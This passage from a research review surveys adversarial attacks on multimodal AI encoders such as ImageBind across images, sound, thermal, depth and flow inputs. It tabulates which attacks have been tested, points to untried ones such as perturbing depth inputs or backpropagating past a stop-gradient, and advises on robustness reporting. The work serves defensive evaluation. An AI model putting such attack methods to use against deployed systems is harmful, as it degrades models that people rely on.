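The tenfold improvement for photographs did not extend to sound, where accuracy under attack rose by less than 4 points and clean accuracy fell by 6.

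The thermal result is weak evidence because, after the second stage, Lu evaluated only ten examples from each of the two classes. An accuracy of 90% means 18 of those 20 images were classified correctly, with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 99%. The attack did not change accuracy at either budget, so it may have failed. Lu evaluated the first stage on the full test sets, where thermal accuracy under attack was below 50%, so part of the apparent gain from the second stage could come from the change of test set.

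Lu tested LanguageBind on the same sound dataset as Liao and colleagues and measured almost the same clean accuracy. Under attack at 4/255, however, Lu measured 14.3% accuracy and Liao and colleagues measured 4.1%, so the two studies' scores are not interchangeable even for a single modality. Lu used only one type of attack from AutoAttack, while Liao and colleagues used all four, which probably explains much of the gap.

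### Newer evaluations

Newer tests mostly cover inputs that researchers had already attacked. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that a substantial portion of attacks involved models that combine images and text, and that attacks on sound and video were less common. It describes test protocols for other models as especially fragmented.

Sawai and Zhou (2026), in *GapAttack*, attacked ImageBind through photographs alone, with a budget of 32/255, four times the largest that Liao and colleagues used. Their results show that it matters which tasks an evaluation covers, as well as which inputs. They compared a standard attack with their own, which also controls how far a photograph's vector moves towards the region where text vectors lie. Both attacks altered each photograph until the cosine between its vector and that of a chosen text reached 0.5.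 A classification test would have shown no difference between them, because ImageBind chose the attacker's class every time. But when other models used the same vectors to write captions or generate images, the standard attack succeeded in 44% of captions and 69% of images, while Sawai and Zhou's succeeded in 49% and 82%.

The same study explains why results for photographs don't automatically carry over to depth maps, even though the encoder puts both in one space. Vectors from different modalities tend to occupy separate regions of that space, and a depth map's vector may lie at a different distance from the class centres than a photograph's. In ImageBind, depth maps also pass through different layers from photographs before reaching the shared space.

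Other attacks target audio and infrared images. *SoundBreak* (2026) attacks models that process audio, video and language by changing only the audio. *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (2026) tests patches on visible and infrared images. Its strongest attack was optimised for classification, but it also made models mention the attacker's chosen object in 30% of captions for visible images and 41% for infrared images.

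Depth is mainly an output in this newer work. *Generating Multi-view Adversarial Examples for Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer* (2026) perturbs several views of a scene, and the attacked network estimates depth, camera positions and a point cloud from them. A trained generator produces the perturbations, so the attack doesn't need a separate search for every scene.

Attacks are also spread unevenly across motion and depth outputs. The related-work section by Oei and colleagues cites seven papers that attack optical flow estimation, two that attack stereo and two that attack scene flow. These models all estimate motion or depth from images, so the counts don't measure how often researchers attack models that take a finished flow field as input.

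### Coverage by modality and type of test

Two other papers are relevant to attacks that change several inputs together. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) perturbs both the camera image and the written instruction given to robot models. *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (2025) surveys attacks on models that combine sound and video, including attacks that put the two out of sync.

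The table gives one or two examples for each type of test. A dash means that none of the works named so far clearly fills that cell, though other published work might. "Unclear" means that a study tested a defence but didn't state whether the attacks targeted the defended model.

| Modality | Direct perturbation | Perturbation through frames | Joint attack | Physical test | Adaptive test of a defence |
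|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Liao and colleagues | Not applicable | *When Alignment Fails* | Brown and colleagues | Zheng and colleagues |
| Video | Liao and colleagues | Not applicable | Audio-visual survey | – | Yang and colleagues |
| Sound | *SoundBreak* | Not applicable | Audio-visual survey | – | Yang and colleagues |
| Thermal or infrared | Liao and colleagues | Not applicable | *Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* | Two methods listed by Wei and colleagues | Unclear: Lu |
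| Event camera | Liao and colleagues | Not applicable | – | – | Unclear: Liao and colleagues |
| Point clouds | Liao and colleagues | Not applicable | Tu and colleagues | Simulation only: Tu and colleagues | Unclear: Liao and colleagues |
| Depth as output | Not applicable | Zhang and colleagues | – | Kusakabe and colleagues | *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* |
| Depth as direct input | Zheng and colleagues | Hasenbalg | Xie and colleagues | Partly: Zhou and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
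| Flow as output | Not applicable | Schmalfuss and colleagues | Hasenbalg | Ranjan and colleagues | Scheurer and colleagues |
| Flow as direct input | Yang and colleagues | Inkawhich and colleagues | – | – | Yang and colleagues |

The dash for physical attacks on sound is the weakest evidence of a gap, because attacks on speech recognition have a separate literature. A filled cell can also reflect narrow testing. Hasenbalg's two entries come from one system, and the three entries for Yang and colleagues' flow and depth inputs come from attacks on one input at a time.

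Depth estimation has some of the strongest evidence in the table. In the adaptive test in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, a scratch optimised against the retrained network changed the relative error by −33.5 percentage points at night, compared with −32.4 points for the original network, so retraining gave no protection in that direction.

Xie and colleagues used digital patches in their joint attack, so their experiment doesn't show whether any physical object could produce the same change through the camera. The experiment did include a real robot arm, which responded correctly to a moving hand in 23 of 25 attempts.

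The evidence on joint changes to colour and depth also includes a mathematical guarantee. *MMCert* (2024) presents a defence with this guarantee and applies it to a model that finds the road using a colour image and a depth map. Its measure counts only the pixels that provably keep the correct label when an attacker changes up to a set number of pixels in each input. Unlike an attack, such a guarantee can understate robustness, because a model may resist changes that the proof doesn't cover. The guarantee covers only a limited number of changed pixels, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who shifts every depth value slightly.

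### Missing models and missing tests

The most obvious untried test is an attack on the depth input of a shared-embedding encoder. ImageBind and LanguageBind both accept depth, but nobody seems to have published such an attack on either. The data and models needed for this test are available. *CodeBind* (2026) compares its depth classification with ImageBind's on two indoor datasets and uses depth maps to retrieve and generate images.

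The attack software is no obstacle either. AutoAttack would work on an encoder that classifies depth maps, because the encoder produces the class scores that AutoAttack needs. The tester would first have to set a perturbation budget in metres. Liao and colleagues ran all their experiments on a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, so cost is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap.

Existing results are not a reliable guide to how ImageBind would respond, because the encoders, data formats and attack budgets differ too much. UniBind's accuracy on point clouds, which record geometry as depth maps do, fell to zero at the smallest budget, but the classifier studied by Zheng and colleagues resisted changes to its depth input better than changes to its colour input.

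Liao and colleagues had a better reason to leave optical flow out of their comparison, since none of the three encoders takes flow as input. Newer models are beginning to use it. *DynaFLIP* (2026) aligns three-dimensional flow with language and with changes between images. A tester would first have to check that a deployed system still uses the flow encoder, which may serve only to train the image encoder. The flow encoder also receives features from the current image, but a stop-gradient, used in training, blocks backpropagation along that path. An attack on the image would have to remove the stop-gradient, or it would miss the image's effect on the result through the flow encoder.

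*FlowWAM* (2026), a robot model that represents actions as optical flow, can be attacked more directly, but only when it receives the flow as an input instead of generating it. The model stores each flow vector as a colour, using the position on a colour wheel to show direction. A limit on the change in colour values would be misleading, because a change of a few brightness levels could reverse the direction of a slow-moving pixel, whose colour is close to that of no motion, but would hardly matter for a fast-moving one. The tester should instead limit the size of the change to the flow vectors and then convert them to colours.

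Other gaps have practical causes. A good result for event cameras would mean little until an encoder can classify unattacked event recordings well. A physical attack on a depth input needs a solid object, and Zheng and colleagues note that printers that reproduce both shape and exact colour were still expensive in 2023. A plain object that changes only the depth would be cheaper and could be a first test.

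A joint attack on colour and flow has neither problem, because the kitchen-video model that Yang and colleagues used already takes both as input. The missing step is to backpropagate from the combined model through the flow estimator to the video frames that both inputs come from, which needs more memory but no new data.

### What a report should state

The abstract by Liao and colleagues describes large drops in accuracy "across all modalities". For UniBind this means the six they tested, and for ImageBind only three. A reader who knows that ImageBind accepts depth could easily assume that depth was among them. A robustness report can prevent this by including the following:

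- **Every input the model accepts**, each marked as tested or untested. Leaving an untested input out of the table makes the gap invisible.
- **The role of depth or flow.** The report should specify whether the model estimates it, receives it directly or computes it on the way to another result, and at which of these points the attack made its changes.
- **The conditions for each modality.** These are the dataset, the number of classes and test inputs, the clean accuracy, the norm, the budget in physical units and the attacks used. If one modality received fewer attacks, its row should carry a note.
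- **The combinations tested.** Separate attacks on colour and depth don't show what happens when an attacker changes both.
- **The task.** Results for classification don't apply to captions, distances or robot movements.

The report should also avoid averaging scores across modalities. If a model keeps 60% accuracy on photographs and 0% on point clouds, the 30% average doesn't reflect its accuracy on either, and adding an easy thermal dataset would raise the average without making the model safer.

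The summary should state the limits as plainly as the results. For a test of ImageBind like the one above, it could read: "We attacked the classification of photographs, thermal images and sound with digital perturbations under an L∞ bound. We did not attack depth maps or several inputs together, and these results should not be used to judge either."
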